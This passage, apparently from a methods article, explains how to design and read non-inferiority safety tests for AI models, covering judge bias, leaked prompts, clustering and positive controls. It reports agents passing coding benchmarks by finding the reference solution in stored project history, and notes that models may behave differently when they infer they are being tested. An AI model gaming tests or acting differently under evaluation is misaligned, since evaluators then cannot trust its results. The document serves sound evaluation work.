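One possible cause is the judge, often another language model, that decides whether an answer or action is harmful. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four such judges a written safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, then reworded the policy. Rewordings that human annotators had certified as equivalent changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the same prompt was rerun. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe".

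The 9.1% is probably too high for an ordinary test. Weng and colleagues deliberately made half of the cases in one of the two data sets ambiguous, compared with only about a tenth in the full set. A more capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess changes under the equivalent rewordings. Changes in both directions also partly cancel out, so one-way changes are more worrying. If a developer scored the reference last year under a strict policy and scores the candidate today under a more lenient one, the candidate will look better however many prompts the test uses. Rescoring both sets of answers under the same policy removes this bias, but not a judge's tendency to overlook harm written in one model's style.

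A test is also biased if the candidate's training data included some of the prompts. Suppose the candidate answers 7% of new prompts harmfully but has learned to refuse every prompt it saw in training. If it saw one in 14 of the test prompts, its measured rate of harmful answers is again half a point too low. Adding newly written prompts reduces this bias, unlike adding more from the same leaked collection. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested models on the newest public problems from a programming site, which reduces the risk of such leaks but doesn't rule them out.

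Models can also pass a task without doing what it was meant to test. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts by AI agents on five benchmarks. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, agents often found the reference solution in the project's stored history. Luo and colleagues took the tasks that all the compared models had passed and measured, for each model, the share in which at least one passing attempt involved a confirmed violation of this kind. This share was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for the later Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

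The test conditions differed, so these figures don't measure a fixed property of each model. The figures also depend on classifications made by language models. Two of the researchers checked 39 cases by hand and agreed on 31, and the automated verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

Even so, the results show how bias can reverse the meaning of a comparison. In the matched sets, Fable 5.1 had 13 fewer passes than Fable 5, but 12 of the lost passes were on tasks where Fable 5 had committed a violation. In a non-inferiority test of programming ability, the newer model could have looked much worse even though most of the passes it lost were illegitimate. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same flaw could exaggerate the reference model's ability and hide a real increase in the candidate's. Adding more tasks with the same flaw would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

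The test prompts may differ from those the model receives in use. Kaur compared the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of word-based similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries, and a measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attackers' requests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

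A mismatch between the test prompts and actual use matters when the candidate is worse mainly on prompts the test leaves out. Suppose the candidate is 1 point worse on requests in English and 6 points worse on requests in other languages, which make up a fifth of its use. Overall, it is 2 points worse. A test entirely in English will measure a difference of about 1 point, and with 10,000 prompts the candidate will pass 95% of the time.

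A model may also behave differently when it infers that a prompt comes from a test. More prompts would then measure its behavior in tests more precisely but wouldn't remove this difference. Kaur argues that combining several kinds of test wouldn't solve the problem either, because if the same inference affects all the results, it limits how much we can learn from them together.

### Repeated and related prompts

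A developer who runs out of prompts can give a model the same ones many times. This reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers. But if the developer counts the results as independent trials, the test will look far more precise than it is.

Suppose the developer samples 50 answers to each of 200 prompts, for a total of 10,000 answers. The correction for prompts that share a template also applies to answers that share a prompt. It divides the number of answers by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is now the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between those answers. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 10,000/25.5, or about 390. Sampling more answers per prompt hardly helps, because the effective size can't exceed 200/0.5, or 400. The developer could reach 400 with 200 more prompts and only one answer to each prompt.

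If the developer treats the 10,000 answers per model as independent, the calculated standard error is 0.31 points when it should be 1.56. Assuming each model has its own 200 prompts, a candidate at the 2-point margin then passes 37% of the time instead of 5%. With 500 answers per prompt instead of 50, it passes 46% of the time. As answers per prompt increase, the pass rate approaches 50% rather than 100%, because the error makes chance differences look real but doesn't bias the comparison toward either model.

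Miller warned against pooling repeated answers in this way and recommended clustered standard errors. These use the data to measure how much answers in the same group resemble each other:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different answers in the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. If answers in a group tend to be all harmful or all harmless, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's data, the correction raised the standard error by 10% for RACE-H, a reading test with a few questions per passage, and by 88% for MGSM, a set of mathematics problems each given in several languages.

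Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two versions of the prompt, to measure how much repetition improves precision. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition could have narrowed the confidence intervals by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most.

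These limits depend on how random the answers are, and Zhou and colleagues used a setting that made the answers fairly predictable. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Repeating each question without limit would then remove two-thirds of the variance and narrow the confidence interval by 42%.

Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. The same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about only the 99 problems tested, because they included lasting differences in difficulty between problems as if these were chance. Safety claims almost always concern new prompts. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

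Having the same judge score an item repeatedly has a similar limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times. Treating the ratings as independent understated the standard error by a median factor of 2.7, so ten ratings gave about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. If the judge consistently scores a certain kind of answer wrongly, averaging its ratings won't correct the error.

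Clustered standard errors can also fail when there are too few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, a model's score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as clustered standard errors, raised this only to 85%.

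The failure is worse with fewer groups. On a programming benchmark, Qiu found that resampled intervals from 40 tasks in two software projects contained the true score 53% of the time. With tasks from only one project, they never did, because variation between projects can't be estimated from a single project. Qiu brought this figure close to 95% in both benchmarks by estimating the correlation from other questions or other models' results and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly. This worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

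Correlation within groups ranged from about 0.04 for the software projects to about 0.74 for the mathematics templates. A developer whose prompts come from a handful of jailbreak templates should measure this correlation rather than assume it is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares methods for calculating intervals and finds that, for grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was accurate across different sample sizes.

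### Tests that miss most of the harm

An error that affects both models equally can still distort a comparison. Suppose a test registers only 40% of harmful answers, whichever model gives them. It then records the reference's 5% harm rate as 2% and a candidate's 9% harm rate as 3.6%. The candidate is 4 points worse but appears only 1.6 points worse, and it passes a 2-point margin 14% of the time on 2,000 prompts, 36% on 10,000 and 90% on 50,000. (These figures use the same standard error as the earlier tables. Using the standard error for the lower recorded harm rates raises the last figure to 99%.) The effective margin on the true harm rates is 2/0.4, or 5 points, so a candidate could almost double the harm rate and still pass.

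In the FDA's terms, this test lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. ICH E10, the international guideline on control groups in drug trials, treats this as a central problem of non-inferiority trials. When a trial finds two drugs similar, both may be effective, or the trial may have lacked assay sensitivity, for example because patients didn't take their pills. This ambiguity doesn't arise when a trial shows that a new drug is better, because the trial has then detected a difference.

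Missed harms also make a superiority test harder to pass. If a safety method cuts the harm rate by 2 points and the test registers 40% of harms, the measured improvement is 0.8 points. On 2,000 prompts, the method then passes about 31% of the time, instead of the 90% expected if the test registered every harm. A developer who wants to show an improvement therefore has a reason to make the test more sensitive, while one who only wants to show that a candidate is not much worse has a reason not to. In a threshold test that also registers 40% of harms, recording none on 299 prompts puts the recorded harm rate below 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.5%.

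In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) use a theoretical model to show how such a shortfall can grow. They place the danger an AI model poses on a single scale and estimate it as the highest level that any test detects. This estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the shortfall stays about the same on average as models improve. If no test covers anything above a certain level, the estimate can't rise past that level however often the tests are repeated, and every further increase in capability adds to the shortfall. Real capabilities don't fall on one scale, but developers face the same problem whenever models' capabilities exceed what the tests cover.

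### Positive controls

A developer can check a test's sensitivity by running it on a positive control, a model that should fail because it is known to be worse than the reference. If the control is 4 points worse and each model gets 10,000 prompts, a fully sensitive test would almost never pass it. If the control does pass, a pass for the candidate would be little evidence that the candidate is non-inferior.

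A control model's failure on a small test is weaker evidence that the test detects harms than failure on a large one. Most models fail a non-inferiority test on 500 prompts, so a control that is 4 points worse would fail 91% of the time even if the test registered only 40% of harms. Reporting how much of the known difference the test found is more informative. If the observed difference on 10,000 prompts is 1.6 points instead of 4, the estimated sensitivity is 40%, with a 90% interval from about 27% to 53%. More trials make such a shortfall easier to detect.

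The developer needs evidence from outside the test to know that the control is 4 points worse. One easy method is to take the reference's answers and replace harmless ones, making up 4% of the total, with answers that experts have judged harmful. This checks the judge, but not whether the prompts would draw harmful answers from a dangerous model. Checking both requires a model that is known to be worse, such as a version without safety training.

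Developers also need controls with harmless answers, because a judge that called every answer harmful would catch all the harm in a positive control. The study by Weng and colleagues tested whether verdicts stayed the same when the written policy was reworded and whether they changed when it became more lenient. A judge that ignored the policy would have passed the first test but failed the second.

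The main objection to using a control is that it may not resemble the failure people are worried about. A control model without safety training may give blunt instructions for making a weapon, which almost any judge will recognise as harmful, while the candidate's harmful answers may be dangerous doses in otherwise sensible medical advice. A test could detect 90% of the control's harmful answers and only 40% of the candidate's, and the control's results wouldn't show this gap. Kaur acknowledges that using any control as a stand-in for the real danger is an assumption. A control also overstates the test's sensitivity if the candidate, unlike the control, behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested.

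The objection limits what a successful control can show, but a failed control is still useful, because a test that misses a large, known difference shouldn't be used to claim that no such difference exists. Using several controls with different weaknesses, including subtle ones, would check for more kinds of failure.

Luo and colleagues ran into this problem when they repaired flawed benchmark tasks. After each repair, they replayed the recorded exploit to check that it no longer worked, a control based on a known failure. In one case the replay failed, but agents could still reach the protected information by another route. So they also had agents attempt the repaired tasks afresh and examined every new pass. After the final repairs, none of these attempts reached the protected information, and all the passes were judged legitimate.

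## Designing a comparison so that a pass carries weight

A developer can prevent most of the weak passes described so far by making a few decisions before running any prompts. Researchers often skip these decisions. *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* (van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 88 medical studies from 1992 to 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. Of these studies, 67% based the claim on a non-significant test for superiority, and only 23% set a margin in advance.

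### A design from start to finish

Suppose the developer wants to replace the reference model because the candidate is cheaper to run. The developer first has to decide what people should be able to conclude from a pass. A test could support this claim: "On requests like those our users sent last month, scored under our written policy, the candidate's harm rate is less than 1 percentage point above the reference's." No set of prompts can show the broader claim that the candidate is safe. Someone who wants to use the candidate in a new country or for a new purpose can see that the quoted claim doesn't cover that use.

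The null hypothesis should then be the feared outcome, that the candidate is worse by 1 point or more, which makes this a non-inferiority test. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give an example of how much this choice matters. A new model scores 0.20 lower than the old one, the largest acceptable loss is 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A developer who releases the model unless a test detects an unacceptable loss will release it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time if the developer requires it to pass a non-inferiority test.

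The developer bases the margin on the consequences of a higher rate of harmful answers. At a million requests a day, an increase of 1 percentage point means 10,000 more harmful answers a day. The developer decides this is the most it would accept for the money saved, because most of these answers are insults and a separate test covers dangerous instructions.

The developer has to reserve part of the margin for bias. They think scoring errors could make the candidate look up to 0.3 points better than it is, so the upper end of the 90% interval must lie below 0.7 points instead of 1.

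Next, the developer chooses how often the candidate should pass if it is no worse, half a point worse, and 1 point worse. The significance level limits the last figure to 5%. The other two depend on the number of prompts. For a 90% chance of passing:

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × s / (m − b − d))²

Here 1.282 corresponds to 90% power, b is the reserve for bias, and d is the true difference at which the developer wants that power. As before, s² is 0.095 for separate prompts. For shared prompts, it is the share of prompts on which the models disagree, which the developer expects to be 4%. With separate prompts, no reserve for bias (b = 0) and no true difference between the models (d = 0), n is 8.56 × 0.095 / 0.01², or about 8,100.

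| Design | Prompts needed | Chance of passing if no worse | If half a point worse | If 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, no reserve | 8,100 per model | 90% | 43% | 5% |
| Separate prompts, planned for a candidate half a point worse | 32,500 per model | almost 100% | 90% | 5% |
| Separate prompts, 0.3 points reserved | 16,600 per model | 90% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Shared prompts, no reserve | 3,400 | 90% | 43% | 5% |
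| Shared prompts, 0.3 points reserved | 7,000 | 90% | 21% | 0.2% |

(The chances assume that there is no bias. If bias uses up the whole reserve, a candidate that is 1 point worse passes the designs with a reserve 5% of the time.)

The developer chooses the last design, with 7,000 shared prompts. An equivalence test would raise the 8,100 prompts in the first row to about 10,300, by the formula in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017). It would also fail a candidate for being much safer, which the developer has no reason to do.

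The 4% is a guess that a small trial on other prompts can check. If the models disagree on 6% of prompts, an equally good candidate will pass only 77% of the time. The developer can also count the disagreements halfway through, without finding out which model did worse, and add prompts if there are more than expected. If many prompts share a template, the developer also has to adjust the standard error for this clustering. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for such data.

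The reserve also determines what the positive control must show. If the test registers only 70% of the harmful answers from both models, a real worsening of 1 point will look like 0.7 points, and that shortfall is the largest the reserve can cover. The developer therefore mixes 140 answers that experts have judged harmful into the reference's harmless answers, and requires the judge to catch at least 108 of them, the fewest that would let the developer reject a sensitivity of 70% or less at the 5% level. The developer also runs a version of the model without safety training on the same prompts, to check that they can draw harmful answers. The reserve would also cover a judge that caught all the reference's harmful answers but missed one in 20 of the candidate's, though not if the judge's sensitivity were also as low as 70%.

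Finally, the developer writes down what it will publish. If the candidate passes, the developer will publish the claim in the words above, with both models' counts of harmful answers, the number of disagreements in each direction, the interval, the reserve and the results of the controls. If the candidate fails, the reference stays in use and the developer will publish the same figures under the heading "non-inferiority not shown", since a failed test doesn't show that the candidate is unacceptable. If a control fails, the developer will report that the test could not support a conclusion, whatever the candidate's score.

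### Where extra prompts should go

If the developer can run many more prompts, it can keep the 1-point margin or tighten it until an equal candidate again has a 90% chance of passing. The table compares the two choices, leaving out the reserve for bias.

| Shared prompts | Margin kept at 1 point: chance of passing if half a point worse | Likelihood ratio, "no worse" against "half a point worse" | Tightened margin | Chance of passing if half a point worse | Likelihood ratio |
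|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 | 43% | 2.1 | 1 point | 43% | 2.1 |
| 13,700 | 90% | 1.1 | 0.5 points | 5% | 18 |
| 54,800 | almost 100% | 1.0 | 0.25 points | almost none | very large |

If the margin stays at 1 point, the extra prompts mainly help acceptable candidates pass. That is worthwhile if good models keep failing the test, but the claim is still "less than 1 point worse". Tightening the margin lets the developer claim "less than half a point worse" or "less than a quarter of a point worse", and a pass is then strong evidence against differences that the original margin allowed.

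With 0.3 points reserved for bias, no number of prompts can support a margin of 0.25 points. Even at the original 1-point margin, the test needs about 85,600 shared prompts for a candidate that is half a point worse to have a 90% chance of passing, because only 0.2 points remain after subtracting the reserve and the half-point difference. If better scoring reduced the reserve to 0.1 points, the test would need 21,400. A developer in this position should probably spend money on improving the judge before buying more prompts.

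### One result, six methods

Statisticians have proposed several other ways to show that a difference is small enough. To compare them, suppose the reference gives 350 harmful answers to the 7,000 shared prompts and the candidate gives 370. Only the reference's answer is harmful on 130 prompts, and only the candidate's is harmful on 150. The observed difference is 20/7,000, or 0.29 points, with a standard error of √280/7,000, or 0.24 points.

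| Method | Result with a limit of 0.7 points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-effect test | Worsening beyond 0.7 points not shown (P = 0.96) | No unacceptable worsening found |
| Two one-sided tests | 90% interval from −0.11 to 0.68 | Pass |
| Region of practical equivalence | 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.75 | Undecided |
| Second-generation p-value | 0.94 | Inconclusive, but mostly compatible with an acceptable difference |
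| Bayes factor for non-inferiority | 6 to 22, depending on the prior | Depends on the required ratio |
| Tightest margin supported | 0.68 points, or 0.98 with the reserve added | None |

The psychologists Kevin Murphy and Brett Myors proposed minimum-effect tests, in which the null hypothesis is that the effect is negligible. Rejecting it shows that the effect is large enough to matter. This is the right test for a developer who claims that a safety method cuts harm by at least 1 point. But if a replacement model passes whenever the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, the test has the same weakness as a rule that requires only "no significant worsening found". With only 100 shared prompts, a candidate that is 2 points worse would pass about 84% of the time.

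The usual equivalence test is Schuirmann's two one-sided tests procedure, which Lakens recommends to psychologists. The developer's non-inferiority test is the first half of this procedure, so the candidate passes that half, with a P value of 0.042.

The psychologist John Kruschke uses the same limits but calls the range between them a region of practical equivalence. He accepts equivalence if the region contains the whole 95% highest density interval, which is the narrowest range that holds 95% of the probability after the data. With a flat prior, this interval is the same as the 95% confidence interval, whose upper end is 0.75. The two methods give different results here only because Kruschke's uses a 95% interval and the other uses a 90% interval.

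Blume, D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues (2018), in *Second-generation p-values*, calculate the fraction of the 95% interval that lies inside the region. A value of 1 means that the data support only negligible differences, and 0 means that they support only differences that matter. If the interval is more than twice as wide as the region, a correction keeps the value at or below 0.5, so that a tiny study can't appear to favour either side. In the example, 94% of the interval lies inside. This does not mean that the candidate has a 94% probability of being acceptable, because the calculation gives every value in the interval equal weight, even though values near the middle fit the data better.

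Blume and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method's chance of wrongly declaring that a negligible effect matters falls to zero as samples grow. In a safety test, that error is a false alarm. The dangerous error is giving a value of 1 to an unacceptable candidate, which happens up to 2.5% of the time when the candidate is exactly at the limit, however large the sample is.

Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues' Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if the difference is below the margin with how probable they are if it is above. They apply it to a pneumonia trial with a margin of 3 percentage points in the death rate. Of the patients on one antibiotic, 9.0% died within 90 days, compared with 11.1% of those on two, and van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues calculate a Bayes factor of 1,308 in favour of non-inferiority. Compared with patients on the other combination, the factor was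 39. (*baymedr* is software that performs such calculations.)

The figure of 1,308 is mostly the P value in another form. The one-sided P value in the first comparison is about 0.0008, which makes (1 − P)/P about 1,250. The two figures are close because the prior is very wide and puts nearly equal weight on the two sides of the margin. Jeffreys's default prior gives half its probability to effects of more than one standard deviation, which for the shared prompts means differences of more than 20 points. With that prior, the Bayes factor in the example is about 22. It falls to 14 with a normal prior that has a standard deviation of 2 points, and to 6 if the standard deviation is half a point, because a developer who already thought a difference above 0.7 points unlikely learns less from the data. On a scale that van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues cite, 22 is "strong" evidence and 14 is only "positive".

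They also argue that a claim of equivalence doesn't need a margin, since a Bayes factor can measure the support for a difference of exactly zero. That measure is unsuitable for choosing a replacement model. If the developer had run 112,000 prompts and again observed a difference of 0.29 points, the Bayes factor would be about 2,700 to 1 against zero (with the 2-point prior), yet the 90% interval would run only from 0.19 to 0.38 and the candidate would easily pass.

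Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated a simulation study that had recommended Bayes factors over the other methods. They used 1,836 combinations of sample size, margin, prior and true effect, after adjusting the cut-offs so that each method wrongly declared equivalence equally often at the margin. Kruschke's method, the Bayes factor and the best frequentist test then performed almost identically. The two one-sided tests did too, except in small samples with narrow margins, where they were less powerful. Holding the error rate at 5% required Bayes factor cut-offs ranging from 4 to 196, so a fixed cut-off such as 10 gives very different protection in different studies. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) likewise links two methods that statisticians had treated as distinct.

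The two approaches still offer different guarantees. Campbell and Gustafson explain that a Bayes factor can minimise the average loss from mistakes over all the differences the prior allows. A non-inferiority test limits the chance of a false pass for every unacceptable candidate, including one just beyond the margin. When the developer who wants the pass also chooses the prior, outsiders can more easily rely on the non-inferiority test's guarantee.

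### Reporting the tightest margin

With the last method in the table, the developer reports the smallest margin on which the candidate would have passed, which is the upper end of the 90% interval. The developer leaves readers to judge that margin instead of declaring a pass or fail.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this method to study whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computation. Ferrara changed the models' activations (the numbers passed between their layers) in some trials, left them alone in matched "sham" trials, and asked the models whether anything had changed. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model's answer points more strongly to a change in an altered trial than in a sham one, which is 50% for guessing.

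Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the result was about 50.07%. Ferrara argues that with so many pairs, an ordinary test would find a difference from 50% too small to matter. In fact the 95% interval for a related measure did exclude chance. Instead of choosing a margin, he calculated the tightest one the data supported:

tightest margin = estimate − 50% + 1.645 × SE

The data ruled out an advantage of 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level and 0.15 points at the 0.01% level, but could not rule out 0.10 points (P = 0.081). Ferrara considers an advantage this small useless for monitoring a model, since 0.1 points means ordering one more pair in a thousand correctly. Reporting these limits is much more informative than reporting "no significant difference", and nobody could have chosen the margin to suit the result.

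However, the bound covers only sampling error. Ferrara dropped pairs with answers the scoring program couldn't read. Counting those answers as "no change detected" would have been equally defensible and would have moved the estimate by 32 times its own size, in the opposite direction. By the usual conversion, that is a shift of about 3.5 points of AUROC, more than 20 times the 0.15-point bound. Ferrara reports this problem and concludes that the estimate can't be read as real discrimination. The bound therefore also depends on the scoring rule.

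The claim is also narrower than the headline because all 11,216 pairs came from two of the eight models. The comparison that included all eight had only 508 pairs and was far less precise. In one of the two models, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the model's stated confidence distinguished altered trials from sham ones with an AUROC of 64.7%. As a positive control, Ferrara trained a model to report such changes, and it was right in all 200 test trials. His method could therefore detect a strong signal, but it might still have missed a weak one.

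A researcher can set a margin in advance and also report the tightest margin that the result would have passed. *Vocabulary Learning During Reading* took its margin from the lower end of a meta-analytic interval for the effect of practice, then reported the smallest effect that its data could reject. In a release decision, the fixed margin prevents the developer from deciding afterwards that 0.98 points is acceptable, and the tightest margin shows readers how close the candidate came to failing.

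### Many harms and many candidates

A candidate can pass an overall test even if it does worse on one kind of harm, so the developer may want to test eight categories separately, each with its own prompts and margin. As with several capability limits, the developer can run each test at the full 5% level if it releases the candidate only when all eight tests pass.

Requiring a candidate to pass all eight tests reduces power. If an acceptable candidate has an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it has only a 43% chance of passing all eight. Needlessly dividing the 5% significance level among the tests would reduce this to about 4%. For a 90% chance of passing all eight, each test needs 98.7% power, which takes about 75% more prompts. The design above would then need 12,200 shared prompts per category, or about 98,000 in all. Spotify also recommends adjusting the power, not the significance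 level, when an experiment has several measures that must not get worse.

Correcting for many tests makes it easier to pass a "no significant worsening" rule. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that was slightly over the limit in one category. When only that category was tested, the model passed under this rule 92.7% of the time. With 32 categories and the usual correction, it passed 99.7% of the time. With an exact non-inferiority test in every category, it passed 2.6% of the time.

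False approvals become more likely when any one pass is enough. Many developers produce several versions of a model and release one that passes. If five versions are all exactly at the margin and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 23% of the time. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, each search tested 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful, and at least one passed in 97.5% of searches. Dividing the 5% significance level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%.

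A less demanding solution is to choose the best version on one set of prompts and test only that version on another. If the developer wants to test several versions, it can fix their order in advance, run each test at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. A harmful version can then pass only if the first harmful version in the order passes, so the chance of a false approval is at most 5%. But one unlucky failure early on blocks every version after it.

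### Looking at the results early

The developer may also want to check the results every 1,400 prompts and stop as soon as the candidate passes. If the developer checks up to five times at the 5% level, a candidate at the limit passes about 13% of the time. Requiring a P value below about 0.017 at each check brings this back to 5%. The developer can then use fewer prompts when the result is clear without increasing the risk of a false pass, as with the sequential test for a dangerous capability.

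Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues argue that Bayes factors need no such correction. They write that someone who stops when the ratio reaches 10 will be wrong once for every ten times they are right. This is true on average over the differences in the prior, if the prior describes the models being tested well, but not for a particular candidate whose true difference is at the limit. With the default prior and a required ratio of 20, that candidate would pass at one of the five looks about 12% of the time, and it would eventually pass if the developer could keep adding prompts indefinitely. A regulator worried about developers who submit borderline models should therefore want the correction whichever method is used.

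Retesting after a failure raises the same problem. Zhang and colleagues treat any repair of a failed candidate as a new attempt, which needs new data and its own share of a total error budget. For example, a developer could allow an error rate of 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt would then need about 8,600 shared prompts instead of 7,000.

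### Writing the plan down first

These rules only work if the developer can't change them after seeing the results. Preregistration means depositing the plan beforehand with a date that nobody can alter. The plan should state the claim, the margin, the number of prompts, the planned looks at the data and the result each control must achieve. It should also cover details such as how unreadable answers will be handled, because in Ferrara's study this mattered far more than sampling error.

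Publishing a plan to test for dangerous capabilities could help people misuse a model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute keep such plans in restricted archives and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. Auditors can still compare the report with what the developer promised in the sealed plan.

Researchers sometimes have good reason to depart from a plan, and readers can decide how much weight to give the departure if it is disclosed. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), a study of changes to models' internal activations, suggested an equivalence margin of 7 percentage points after the main results were known. The 98% intervals, chosen to allow for five separate claims, fell within this margin for all five comparisons. The study labels the analysis exploratory and states that nobody had independently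 established 7 points as negligible. Ferrara found that one of his checks had a badly designed pass criterion, which became harder to meet as the check became more precise. He reported the failure, explained the mistake and left the warning in the published files.

### Objections: cost and false precision

The design requires scoring 14,000 answers for one overall claim, and about 14 times as many for eight categories. It also fails most candidates that are half a point worse, even though the developer declared a drop of that size acceptable. Keeping the reference is then a loss if the candidate would have saved money or handled some users better.

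Testing both models on the same prompts cuts the number needed by more than half in the running example. The number also depends on the statistical method. Zhang and colleagues offer a bound that is valid for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, but for a 1-point margin with no reserve, it would take about 211,000 shared prompts to guarantee 90% power, compared with 3,400 by the ordinary formula. They tried this bound on small models that recognise handwritten digits, with a 3-point margin and about 36 test images per digit, and every candidate failed. By their general formula, a candidate would have had to score about 38 points better than the old model on every digit to pass. Zhang and colleagues present this as a lesson about power, but a calculation could have shown the problem before they ran the test.

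In other cases the developer can't afford a large enough sample. For example, nobody can recruit thousands of novices for a laboratory trial every time a new model appears. The developer should then publish the tightest margin that the data support, even if it is very wide, acknowledge that the claim is weak, and defend the release on other grounds.

The other objection is that a margin of exactly 1 point is more precise than anyone can justify. The developer couldn't explain why 1 point is acceptable and 1.1 is not, and its 0.3-point reserve for bias is even more of a guess. Researchers sometimes have no basis for a margin at all. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, which compared surveys in 43 countries, found no earlier results to use and adopted the convention that a change of less than a tenth of a standard deviation is negligible. For a harm rate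 of 5%, that convention would let the rate rise by about 2.2 points. Lakens suggests that psychologists without a better basis use the smallest effect their resources let them test, which is 0.41 standard deviations with 100 participants per group. For the same harm rate, this would be 9 points, and neither approach is acceptable for a safety test.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) reply in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that subjectivity in the margin is not a flaw, because an explicit margin exposes a judgement that researchers would otherwise make silently. They give the example of a drug that weakens muscles, perhaps by making them more acidic. Earlier work suggests that acidity would have to change by about 0.3 pH units to weaken a muscle, so a researcher could set the margin at 0.1. Others might argue for 0.15, but 0.5 would be unreasonable. The reasoning behind a margin for harm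 rates can be similarly rough and still rule out most of the values a developer might be tempted to use.

The objection is strongest when the result is close, as in the example, where the candidate passes at 1 point but would fail at 0.9. A developer can't remove that arbitrariness, but it can let readers apply their own limits. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares decision-making models using a preregistered margin of 2 points, recommends a smaller margin for users for whom a wrong action has serious consequences, and its analysis software lets them enter one. If the developer publishes the 150 and 130 disagreements along with its margin and its reserve, a reader who thinks the limit should be half a point can quickly work out that the candidate fails at that limit.
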